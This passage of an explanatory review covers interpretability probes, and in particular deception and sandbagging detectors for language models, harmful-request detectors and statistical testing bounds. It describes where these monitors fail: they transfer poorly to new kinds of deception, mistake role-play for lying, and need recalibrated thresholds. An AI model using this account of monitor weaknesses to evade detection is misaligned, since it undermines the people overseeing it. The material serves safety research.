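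Each detector assigns a weight to every neuron in the layer, and the list of weights defines a direction. The cosine of the angle between the two rock detectors' directions was −0.024, whereas identical directions would have a cosine of 1. Over all 32 concepts the cosine averaged 0.087 (the main text gives 0.078), an angle of about 85°. Two random directions in a layer of 512 neurons typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so detectors of the same concept were only slightly more alike than random directions.

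### How two good detectors can point in different directions

A detector multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The sum changes only when the activations move along the direction set by the weights, and many directions may separate the same labelled examples.

The simplest reason is a confound. A layer might have two neurons, one that responds to life, like system R, and one that responds to fur, like system M. On the original four photographs, detectors with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) both recognise living things perfectly, although their directions are at right angles. A photograph of a frog would distinguish the two detectors, because a frog is alive but has no fur.

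Directions can also differ when both detectors have learned the right concept. Suppose a chair in a photograph always raises the activations of two neurons by 1. In photographs of homes, everything else in the picture makes the first neuron vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the second with a standard deviation of 3. In photographs of streets, it is the other way round. If these variations are independent and follow bell curves, the best weight for neuron i is proportional to

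$$w_i=\frac{\mu_i^{+}-\mu_i^{-}}{\sigma_i^{2}}$$

where μᵢ⁺ and μᵢ⁻ are the neuron's average activations with and without a chair, and σᵢ is its standard deviation. The weights are (11.1, 0.11) for homes and (0.11, 11.1) for streets, and the cosine between them is 0.02. Each detector has an AUC of 0.99 on its own photographs and 0.59 on the other kind. Yet the network represents chairs in exactly the same way in both places. Each detector has learned to rely on the neuron that is quieter in its training photographs.

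Finally, some weights may not matter. If the second neuron had the same activation for every input in the probe set, a detector with weights (1, 10) would rank the inputs exactly as one with weights (1, 0) does, although the cosine between the two weight vectors is only 0.1. Training usually penalises large weights, which keeps these irrelevant ones small, but a layer of hundreds or thousands of neurons may have many of them.

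All three explanations are compatible with a low cosine similarity, so a researcher also has to apply each detector to the other dataset. In the chair example, accuracy drops on the other dataset, but retraining on a mixture of homes and streets would give both neurons a useful weight. In the life and fur example, retraining helps only if the new examples include a frog or a fur coat.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe set that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the network's last step on each image set and checked how often it reproduced the original network's scene predictions. The predictions matched for 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal, so ADE20k was the better choice for this network, though far from perfect. A probe set that matches the training data suits a population claim about similar photographs,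 but it also preserves any confounds in them, and only a crossed design can separate the confounded factors.

### Sparse autoencoders

Labels are not the only source of the problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a dictionary of features from a layer's activations without any labels. It approximates each list of activations a as

$$a\approx Dz$$

where each column of the table D is the direction of one feature, and z lists how strongly each feature is present. Training favours a close approximation in which most entries of z are zero. Researchers name the features afterwards, often from the inputs that activate them most, so the names can mislead in the same way as they did for BERT's neurons.

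The features themselves also depend on the inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, an autoencoder cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. Suppose a network represents life by one vector and fur by another, and adds the two for a furry animal. If every living thing in the data has fur and nothing else does, each list of activations contains both vectors or neither. A dictionary that combines the two vectors into a single feature can then reproduce every input exactly, using one non-zero entry where separate features would need two. Training therefore favours the merged feature. The merged feature would fit a frog poorly, because the frog's activations would contain the vector for life but not the one for fur.

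Measuring how much the dataset matters in practice is harder, because the features vary even when the data stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, a Meta language model, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. So a 30% overlap between autoencoders trained on two different datasets would not be evidence that the datasets made a difference. A fair test would be to train several autoencoders on each dataset and check whether the overlap is lower between datasets than within them.

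*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders can work well with much less data than usual, but that their features become reproducible only with larger amounts. An autoencoder may therefore reconstruct activations accurately even though its features still depend partly on chance during training. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) treats reliance on outside datasets as a problem in itself and tries to train autoencoders without them.

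### Detecting deception

Safety researchers would like to use detectors to monitor AI models, particularly for deception, because they cannot rely on what a deceptive model says. Researchers trained the first such detectors on lists of true and false statements. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some of these detectors misclassified negated versions of statements they had been trained on.

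A newer method tries to detect the intention to deceive. The researcher gives the model a factual statement as if it were the model's own answer, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The researcher then trains a detector to tell from the model's activations which instruction it received. The detector uses only activations from the start of the statement, such as "The blue whale is the", because the end would reveal whether the statement is true. Earlier work reported AUCs above 0.96 for detectors of this kind on tests such as concealed insider trading, but the detectors also tended to flag harmless fiction and role-play.

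Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such detectors on Google's Gemma 2 9B while varying four parts of the recipe, and measured how much of the variation in AUC each part explained. They repeated the analysis on the larger Llama 3.3 70B:

| What varied | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| The layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| The set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
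| The part of the response used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The instructions matter so much because they define the difference that the detector learns. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the detectors respond to deceptive intent rather than to the subject of the statement. This fits the numbers, although a factor's share also depends on how widely it varied. All the training texts were sets of roughly 200 factual statements, so stories, negotiations or computer code might make more difference than the low figure for these texts suggests.

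The researchers then asked whether one good pair of instructions would be enough. They wrote pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, bluffing, forgery and lying under pressure, and tested the detectors on ten datasets of Gemma's own honest and deceptive responses. The standard instructions gave an average AUC of 0.689. The best single detector, chosen on a small validation set, raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best detector for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

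That last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each detector after seeing its results on the same dataset. To check how much was luck, they split each dataset in half and chose the best detector on one half. It also ranked first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new test scenarios for each of the 16 kinds of deception, so that they knew in advance which detector should work. The matching detector beat the standard one for 12 kinds and ranked among the top three for 8. Matching therefore helps, but several detectors also did well on kinds of deception they weren't designed for, so they probably share a more general signal.

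The gains varied greatly between datasets. When the scenario simply told the model to lie, the standard detector scored 0.984 and matching added 0.001. On a test where models face pressure to contradict facts they know, the standard detector scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, and the detector for lying under pressure scored 0.697. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation and is asked about the 737 MAX. It answered truthfully, but the standard detector flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the detector may respond to whether an answer departs from what the role requires, which would be hard to tell from dishonesty in most of the training examples.

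Detectors trained on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain enough information to recognise nearly every kind of deception tested, but a detector trained on one set of inputs often finds a direction that doesn't work on another. The researchers advise developers to decide which kind of deception worries them, then train and test for it. This is sensible if developers can list the dangers in advance, but it offers little protection against a kind of deception that nobody thought of.

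### Detecting harmful requests when the model changes

Developers regularly replace their models, and retraining every detector each time takes work. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a detector of harmful requests still works on a model's successors. The study used four base models, trained only to predict text, and two successors of each: a chat model, and a reasoning model trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

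The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. For instance, one safe request asks how to kill a Python process, and an unsafe one asks how to kill a person. This partly separates alarming vocabulary from real harm, which is a useful precaution because earlier detectors of malicious requests had relied on trigger words and done no better than a program that counted words.

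The detectors could still rank requests when Tsatsos applied them to the successor models. On XSTest, their AUC was 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models and changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on the successors. On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. Yet the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°.

The geometry explains why such an angle does little harm. If the scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, then

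$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If the activations also scatter equally in every direction, a turn by an angle θ multiplies d by cos θ. An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a d of 1.81. A turn of 30° reduces d to 1.57 and the AUC to 0.87, whereas a turn of 85°, like the average in the study of scene concepts, would reduce the AUC to 0.54. On the reasoning models, the detectors kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angles predict. Part of the turn was probably in directions to which the detectors do not respond. The size of the angle did not predict the change in AUC, so Tsatsos recommends testing a detector on the new model and not inferring its accuracy from the angle.

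Changing the prompts did more damage than changing the model. The best classifier that saw only the text of a prompt had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the detectors. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640 and the detectors scored 0.669 to 0.840, so for one of the models the activations gave almost no advantage over the words. At their default threshold, the detectors on the base models flagged:

| Prompts in the second test | Share flagged |
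|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 59% to 81% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 29% to 42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0% to 3% |

The labels "harmful" and "harmless" came from the benchmark's moderation, so some of the apparent false alarms may be labelling errors. But such errors are unlikely to explain why the detectors flagged a third of the harmless requests. The detectors seem to respond partly to the appearance of harm, even though their training was meant to separate it from actual harm.

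How serious this is depends on what users ask. Suppose the detector receives 10,000 requests and flags 70 of the 100 harmful ones, 140 of the 400 that only sound harmful, and 95 of the 9,500 ordinary ones. Then 70 of its 305 alarms are correct. Without the requests that only sound harmful, 70 of 165 would be correct. Readers can't work out either figure from the detector's AUC on a fixed benchmark.

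Thresholds were also less stable than rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful ones in OR-Bench. The default threshold caught far more of the same OR-Bench prompts, so the 90% threshold must have been stricter. That strictness would make sense if the 90% was measured on the detector's training prompts. With thousands of weights and only 450 prompts, a detector can separate the two classes more widely in training than on new prompts, so overfitting may explain part of the drop. The default threshold also behaved differently on the reasoning models, where it flagged a larger share of alarming but harmless requests, between 38% and 68%. An auditor can reuse the detector, but needs fresh labelled prompts to set its threshold.

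### Looking for directions that transfer

Restricting the choice of directions might help if the activations contain the right information but training picks the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained deception detectors for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios and tested them on other kinds of deception. They found the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most (the top 100 principal components), then looked for a smaller group of these that would also work for other kinds of deception.

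To test how well a detector trained on role-playing could transfer, they chose its components using labelled examples from each test dataset. Between 7 and 14 components were enough. A detector restricted to the components that the original detector weighted most heavily transferred about as poorly as the original.

In practice, nobody has labelled examples of the deception they have yet to encounter. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed a language model the eight training responses at each end of every component, asked it to describe the contrast, and had it rate how well that contrast would apply elsewhere. They kept the 19 components that received the highest rating twice. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, this recovered much less of the possible gain than on a false report about insider trading:

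| Test | AUC with all activations | AUC with components chosen by description | AUC with components chosen using test labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

The descriptions come from the extreme examples in a single dataset, a practice that misled researchers about BERT. They were still useful here, perhaps because the method only needed ratings that favoured abstract contrasts over superficial ones, not a correct name for each component. The study used one model and one training dataset, so it is too early to say how often the method would help.

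In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer ten questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. A detector then receives only each response's positions along these three directions, so it has far fewer opportunities to pick up accidental features of its training data.

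They tested this on five datasets of deception and, with a separate set of characters, on five of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the training and test datasets differed, the three-number detectors did better than detectors trained on all the activations for most pairs of datasets. Some did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset, as expected if accidental features help there. A larger model, Llama 3 8B, gave broadly similar results. A combined set of characters also helped detectors transfer between deception and sycophancy, and helped most where ordinary detectors had transferred poorly.

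The characters and their questions are also a biased probe set. All ten questions for the deceptive characters concern what to leave out, for example when handing over a project or summarising a risk. The resulting directions may therefore work better for detecting lies of omission than fabrication, and a monitor for fabricated results would need characters who fabricate.

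## Judging how far a result extends beyond the probed inputs

Detectors of deception often fail on kinds of deception that their training examples left out. Any comparison between two systems carries the same risk on inputs that nobody probed. If those inputs come from the same distribution as the probe set, we can easily calculate an upper limit on how often the systems disagree. If the distribution has shifted by a known amount, we can still calculate a limit, but it is weaker. For inputs that could never have entered the probe set, the conclusion depends on what we assume about the systems.

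### Random inputs from the same distribution

Suppose a researcher draws n inputs at random from those a model meets in use, and the model agrees with the trusted reference on all of them. The calculation needs a yes-or-no outcome for each input, such as whether a detector's answer matches a human label. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of drawing n inputs without a single disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

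$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For n = 1,000, the bound is 0.3%. This is good support for the population claim, but it still allows up to 30,000 disagreements over ten million uses. To reduce that to one, the researcher would need 30 million random inputs.

Medical researchers use the same formula, the "rule of three", when a side effect does not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that zero observed events do not show a treatment to be harmless. It also advises reviewers to check how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. This matters here too because a comparison that detects only half of all disagreements has a bound of 0.6%, not 0.3%. The rule gives a worst case rather than an estimate, so it can overstate how often an unobserved side effect really occurs,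 as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out.

The researcher also has to fix n in advance. With one disagreement the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n. Someone who wants a bound of 0.3% might test 1,000 inputs and stop if there are no disagreements, continue to 1,580 if there are any and stop if there is at most one, then continue to 2,100 if there are more and stop if there are at most two. Each bound is valid alone, but this procedure gives the model three chances to pass. If its true disagreement rate is exactly 0.3%, it passes about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

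*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with a bound that holds after every input simultaneously, so a tester can check it after each one and stop at any time. The bound covers the chance of a new kind of failure, since developers can often fix or plan for the kinds they have already seen. Li, Hays and colleagues tried it on about 5,000 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 categories. The bound took 3,045 sessions on average to fall below 10%, because the agents failed in so many different ways that new kinds kept appearing. With no failures at all, the rule of three would have reached 10% after about 30 sessions.

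A different approach is to look for warning signs in inputs that have not yet caused a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's answer shows an unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They then assume that the highest of these probabilities rises with the number of queries, and that its logarithm shrinks toward zero by the same factor with every tenfold increase. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third. Two more tenfold increases take it to about −1.78, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is 1.7%.

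When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. Such forecasts are useful for finding problems before release. But each forecast relies on the ten highest probabilities in the sample, so it is sensitive to which queries the sample contains. It also assumes that the same trend continues beyond the sample and that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test.

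### A known shift between testing and use

Suppose 1% of the probe inputs are medical photographs, but a hospital then adopts the model and 20% of its inputs in use are medical. Medical photographs are now 20 times as likely as they were in the probe set. Let w be the largest such ratio for any input, and let D be the set of inputs on which the two systems disagree. Then

$$P_{\text{use}}(D)=\sum_{x\in D}P_{\text{use}}(x)\;\le\; w\sum_{x\in D}P_{\text{probe}}(x)=w\,P_{\text{probe}}(D)$$

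so the bound grows by a factor of w at most. Here 0.3% becomes 6%, or 600,000 disagreements in ten million uses. The worst case can really occur. If the systems disagree on 30% of medical photographs and on nothing else, the rate is 0.3% in the probed distribution and 6% in the hospital. Drawing a new sample of 1,000 photographs with the hospital's own proportions, and again finding no disagreement, would bring the bound back to 0.3%.

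When the researcher knows the ratio for each input, weighting each disagreement by its ratio gives a better estimate than the worst case. A disagreement on a medical photograph counts 20 times, and one on any other photograph counts 0.81 times (80%/99%). Three disagreements among ordinary photographs in a sample of 1,000 then give an estimated rate in use of 0.24%. But a single disagreement on a medical photograph adds two percentage points. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, note that such weighted estimates vary widely when the original sample barely covers some of the inputs in use. Li and colleagues show how a tester can limit the ratio. If at least one test input in five comes from the distribution of actual use, no ratio can exceed five, however the tester picks the rest.

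Researchers rarely know the ratios exactly, and having to estimate them makes it much harder to show that a result will hold after a shift. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, studied question-answering systems that must answer a minimum share of questions while keeping the error rate among their answers low. Their procedure either certifies that a system will meet both targets after a shift or refuses to certify it. In 1,024 simulated settings, the version given the exact ratios certified 583, and the version that estimated them certified 8. Neither issued a false certificate. The procedure refused to certify in a test with real data, where the questions shifted from one public collection to another.

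Another bound adds a measure of the shift to the original error rate instead of multiplying by one. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, adds the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. In the hospital example this distance is 19 percentage points, so the bound is 19.3%, much worse than the multiplicative bound of 6%. The additive bound is more useful if 1% of inputs in use are of a completely new kind and the rest are distributed as before. No finite w exists in that case, because the new inputs had no chance of entering the probe set, but the additive bound is only 1.3%. It counts all the new inputs as disagreements, which is the best anyone can do without knowing more about them. A small sample from actual use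 does not by itself establish how large the distance is, as the same paper notes.

Even a valid bound on a model's error rate can stop holding when the model's use changes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out a structured argument that an AI system is safe, with a separate step for the claim that the error rate will not drift after release. It supports that step with continued training during use, but acknowledges that this support fails where even a few errors could cause great harm.

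### Inputs that had no chance of selection

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows the difference between a situation that is rare in the collected data and one that is missing from it. The researchers built a warning system designed to miss 5% of dangerous situations and varied how often the robot started in the upper half of a room. When a quarter or half of the collected data came from the upper half, the miss rate stayed near 5% however often the robot later started there. When none of the data came from there, the miss rate rose sharply as upper-half starts became more common.

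In an example from Johansson and colleagues, points lie in a square, and the correct label is whether a point is in the upper half. The labelled points are all in the upper left or lower right corner, and the points to be labelled later are all in the other two corners. The rule "label it as upper if it is on the left" is correct for every labelled point, so the labelled data can't distinguish it from the correct rule, but it is wrong for every later point. A probe for life could fail in the same way by detecting fur if the probe set contained only furry animals and hairless objects and the probe was then used on frogs and fur coats.

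*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that, for some learning problems, no amount of labelled data from the old distribution can replace a sample from the new one.

### Changing a layer without changing any probed activation

With a linear layer we can prove exactly what a probe set leaves open. Such a layer multiplies the list of d numbers it receives, x, by a table of weights, W. The probe inputs reach the layer as the lists x₁, …, xₙ. They span the space if scaling them and adding them up can produce every possible list of d numbers. If they do not, there is a direction v, other than zero, at right angles to all of them, which means that v⊤xᵢ = 0 for every probe input. Now replace the weights with

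$$W'=W+uv^{\top}$$

where u is any list with one number per output of the layer. For each probe input, W′xᵢ = Wxᵢ + u(v⊤xᵢ) = Wxᵢ, so every probed activation is exactly as before. For any input with v⊤x ≠ 0, the output changes by u(v⊤x). Since we can choose u freely, we can turn the layer's response to that input into anything we like.

This is how system R can become system M. We can describe each photograph by two numbers, the first for life and the second for fur. The dog and the cat are (1, 1), and the car and the cup are (0, 0). All four points lie on one line, and v = (1, −1) is at right angles to it. R has the weights (1, 0) because it responds only to life. If we choose u = −1, the new weights are (1, 0) − (1, −1) = (0, 1), which are the weights of M. The four photographs produce the same activations as before, but a frog, at (1, 0), now produces 0 instead of 1.

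Spanning the input space of a layer that receives 4,096 numbers takes at least 4,096 probe inputs, and most published comparisons of brains and networks use far fewer. Even a large set won't span the space if all its inputs are mixtures of the same few patterns. Shirakawa and colleagues found a related problem in brain decoders.

The converse is more encouraging. Suppose we know that both systems are linear, that they agree on every probe input, and that the probe inputs span the space. Any new input is then a combination of probe inputs, x = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, and

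$$W'x=\sum_i c_i\,W'x_i=\sum_i c_i\,Wx_i=Wx$$

The systems therefore agree on every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the probe set. In the two-feature example, the dog and the frog are enough to settle how any linear system treats every combination of life and fur. (If the layer also adds a constant to its output, one more input is necessary.)

Measurement error weakens this guarantee when the probe inputs barely span the space. Suppose we use a partly shorn dog at (1, 0.9) instead of a frog. The frog is then ten times the shorn dog minus nine times the ordinary dog, so an error of 0.01 in each recording can become an error of 0.19 in the prediction for the frog. Probe inputs that differ clearly in every direction give much more reliable predictions.

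This proof depends almost entirely on the assumption of linearity, which is false for whole networks. Most networks contain units that stay at zero until their input passes a threshold. We could add to system R a unit that outputs max(0, fur − 1). It would output zero for the dog, the frog, the fur coat and the cup, although these photographs cover every combination of life and fur. But it would respond to an animal with twice as much fur as the dog. Like a grue-like concept, such a unit is consistent with all the evidence so far. To rule it out, we need some reason to think that real networks don't contain it.

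### Dimensions that many networks share

One possible reason to extend a result beyond the probed inputs is the universal core of features that Hosseini and colleagues proposed. If it exists, a researcher who has tested many networks thoroughly might trust a new one on inputs nobody has tried, much as a doctor expects a new patient's heart to work like other hearts.

In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) looked for such a core in over 200,000 dimensions of vision networks. Each dimension was a direction along which a layer's activations varied across photographs. They measured a dimension's universality by how well the activations of other networks predicted it, and its similarity to the brain by how well fMRI recordings predicted it. The recordings came from eight people who all viewed the same 872 photographs. The study used three sets of trained networks,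 one varying in random starting weights, one in architecture and one in task.

In all three sets, most dimensions were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. A small subset recurred across networks, and these dimensions were by far the most similar to the brain. Untrained networks also shared dimensions, but those matched the brain much less well, so the shared, brain-like dimensions must come mainly from learning. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

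That last result is good evidence for a core, but it also shows that a standard comparison with the brain covers few of the network's dimensions. If fewer than ten dimensions account for almost the whole score, we can learn very little from the score about the hundreds of others, which may also affect what the network does.

The May 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, describes each of 162 models by 50 dimensions, derived from the similarities among 22,248 photographs of objects. On a scale where 1 means that a dimension recurs in every other model, the highest score was 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agreed at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of the maximum achievable score. Model-specific dimensions contributed as much to a model's similarity structure as universal ones did. People could find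 no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal.

The researchers repeated the analysis on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show objects in cluttered scenes and from unusual angles. The models that had scored high on universality mostly did so again (rank correlation of 0.81). This is encouraging evidence about the ranking of models, but it does not show that a particular dimension responds to the same thing in both collections. Chen and Bonner used only natural photographs, so their results leave the same question open. Features that tend to occur together in the photographs, such as life and fur, could be mistaken for one universal dimension.

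Shared dimensions therefore give some reason to expect a result on one set of photographs to hold on another, at least for broad categories of object. They give much less reason to expect this for the parts of a model that other models lack, which a safety audit also has to cover.

### Simple explanations and simplified models

We could also assume that training favours simple functions. It would be odd for a network to learn a unit that responds only to animals with twice as much fur as the dog, since nothing in ordinary training rewards it. Theorists have similarly proposed that very large networks generalise well because training limits their effective complexity. If training does favour simple functions, we can dismiss most of the contrived systems that fit only the probe set.

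The simplicity assumption rules out far-fetched alternatives but leaves plausible confounds. Fur, for example, is directly visible in a photograph, so it may well be a simpler feature for a network to learn than life. Separating the two still requires a crossed design.

Expecting a simple description of a network to be the right one is also risky. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when researchers replace a model with a simplified version that is easier to interpret. They trained small transformers on sequences of 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep. The models had to predict which bracket would close a pair that had opened at least ten positions earlier, which meant finding the most recent bracket that was still open. They learned to do this almost perfectly, even for arrangements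 of brackets absent from the training data, and were right about 75% of the time when the nesting was deeper than in training.

The researchers then simplified the queries and keys, the lists of numbers that determine which earlier brackets the model attends to. They recorded these lists for 1,000 training sequences and kept only the few directions in which they varied most. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements. On new arrangements, the simplified model often differed from the original, which was still nearly perfect. Even with eight directions, the simplified model did poorly at depths of 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. It seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lost finer detail that mattered only on unfamiliar sequences.

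Another simplification erred in the opposite direction and would have led someone to overestimate how well the original model generalised. When the researchers made the model attend only to the bracket it had ranked highest, its predictions matched the original's on familiar and new arrangements, but it did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting.

The results were similar, though less dramatic, for larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. Simplifying a component that copies earlier words reduced the match on repeated words to 75% in Java and 61% in the unfamiliar languages. The match was not noticeably worse on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because the surrounding code often reveals which bracket comes next. The models were still small and were simplified in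 only one way at a time, so the size of the effect in current language models is uncertain.

The probe inputs are part of the explanation. Directions in which the activations hardly vary on familiar inputs look unimportant, so the simplification discards them, even though the model may need them on other inputs. But a better probe set may not be enough, because networks can represent a feature weakly and still use it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. The two strongest directions of its representation were enough to recover the easy feature perfectly, but recovering the hard one better than chance took at least four.

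### Changing activations directly

An intervention, such as removing the component of the activations along one direction, can provide evidence beyond the probe set, which recordings cannot. R and M give the same output on each of the original four photographs. But if we take the dog's numbers, (1, 1), and lower the second to 0 before they enter the layer, we get the frog's activations without a photograph of a frog, and R still outputs 1 while M outputs 0.

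In a real network, the researcher first has to find the direction for fur, and cannot try every direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. Altering activations will also create some that no real input could produce, and the network's response to these may be irrelevant to how it behaves in use.

The results of interventions also depend on the probe inputs. Friedman and colleagues' simplifications are interventions, since they replace part of a working model's activations to test whether its predictions change. On familiar sequences the predictions hardly changed, which would normally count as evidence that the discarded directions play no part in the task. But the same intervention changed many predictions on new arrangements. An intervention that has no effect on the probe set therefore supports a claim only about those inputs, and the researcher has to repeat it on others before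 claiming more.

If removing a direction changes the output in the predicted way on photographs, drawings and written descriptions, the network is much less likely to be relying on a feature found only in photographs. We still don't know whether it would use the direction in the same way on a fourth kind of input.

### What matching outputs imply about representations

In the last layer of many networks, two models that always give the same answers also have the same representations. This is convenient because outputs are easier to compare on a large scale than activations. A linear readout turns that layer's representation, f(x), into a score for each possible answer. In a language model, the possible answers are the words or word fragments that could come next.

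Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a version that makes the role of the probe inputs explicit. Suppose two models have representations f and f* with the same number of dimensions, d, and readouts Λ and Λ*. If they give identical scores to a set of inputs, then Λ*f*(x) = Λf(x) for each of them. When both readouts have rank d, they lose no information, so we can undo Λ* and obtain

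$$f^{*}(x)=B\,f(x)$$

with the same table B for every input in the set. If the representations of these inputs also span the space, B is unique and reversible. The two models then contain the same information in this layer, and a detector for any concept in one has an exact counterpart in the other.

The spanning condition is the same as in the proof about linear layers, but the conclusion is weaker because the theorem covers only the inputs the researcher compared. The layers that produce f and f* are not linear, so identical scores on one set of inputs don't imply identical scores on another.

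Another weakness is that real models almost never give identical outputs. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that nearly identical outputs are not enough to guarantee similar representations. In their construction, each model's inputs form one cluster per label, with a label vector pointing at each cluster. The second model has the same clusters in a different order, so no linear transformation turns one arrangement into the other. As the label vectors get longer, both models eventually give almost 100% probability to the same label for any given input, and the order of the clusters has almost no effect on the output.

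They measured the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities, and the similarity of the representations by the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 if one is a linear transformation of the other:

| Length of label vectors | KL divergence of outputs | Similarity of representations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
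| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in real image classifiers with two-dimensional representations. Two training runs of the same network performed about equally well, but one placed trucks between cars and ships and the other placed them between cars and horses, and the similarity of their representations was 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof because the two networks' outputs were not very close (a KL divergence of about 1.1). It shows only that networks can perform equally well with different representations, which is less surprising. In simulations, wider networks had more similar representations, so the problem may be less severe in large models.

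*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much the same team, instead compares models by their logits, the scores a model converts into probabilities. Logits differ noticeably even among very unlikely answers, so they preserve information that probabilities hide. If the distance between two models' logits is small enough, their representations are guaranteed to be close to linear transformations of each other.

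A small KL divergence gives a similar guarantee only if no answer is too unlikely. If every answer has a probability of at least τ, the squared logit distance is at most 4(ln τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. For τ = 0.001 that factor is about 190,000, so the guarantee is useful only when the divergence is tiny. Language models routinely give words probabilities far below 0.001.

This matters in practice because developers often train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Nielsen and colleagues trained teachers to recognise 33 classes of bird. Detectors could also read 33 attributes, such as crest colour, from the teachers' representations. Students that learned to match the teacher's probabilities named the birds at least as well as the teacher did, but detectors trained on these students' representations identified the attributes only slightly more often than chance (1 in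 33). Students that learned to match the logits retained much more of the attribute information, and one version scored 17 percentage points below the teacher on the attributes.

Tsatsos, by contrast, found that detectors of harmful requests still worked on models trained on another model's written reasoning. Those models started from the weights of the base model on which the detector was trained, which probably explains much of the difference. So a shared origin is better evidence of shared representations than similar answers are. If the student and teacher have neither a shared origin nor matching logits, an auditor should test the student's representations separately, even if the two models' answers are indistinguishable.

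Lee and Kondor point out that for any collection of linear detectors, there may be directions in which the activations can change without affecting any detector's score. Two models could therefore have the same score on every detector and differ arbitrarily in those directions. Adding detectors reduces the number of such directions, but someone has to think of the concepts and find labelled examples of them.

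### Backdoors that testing cannot find

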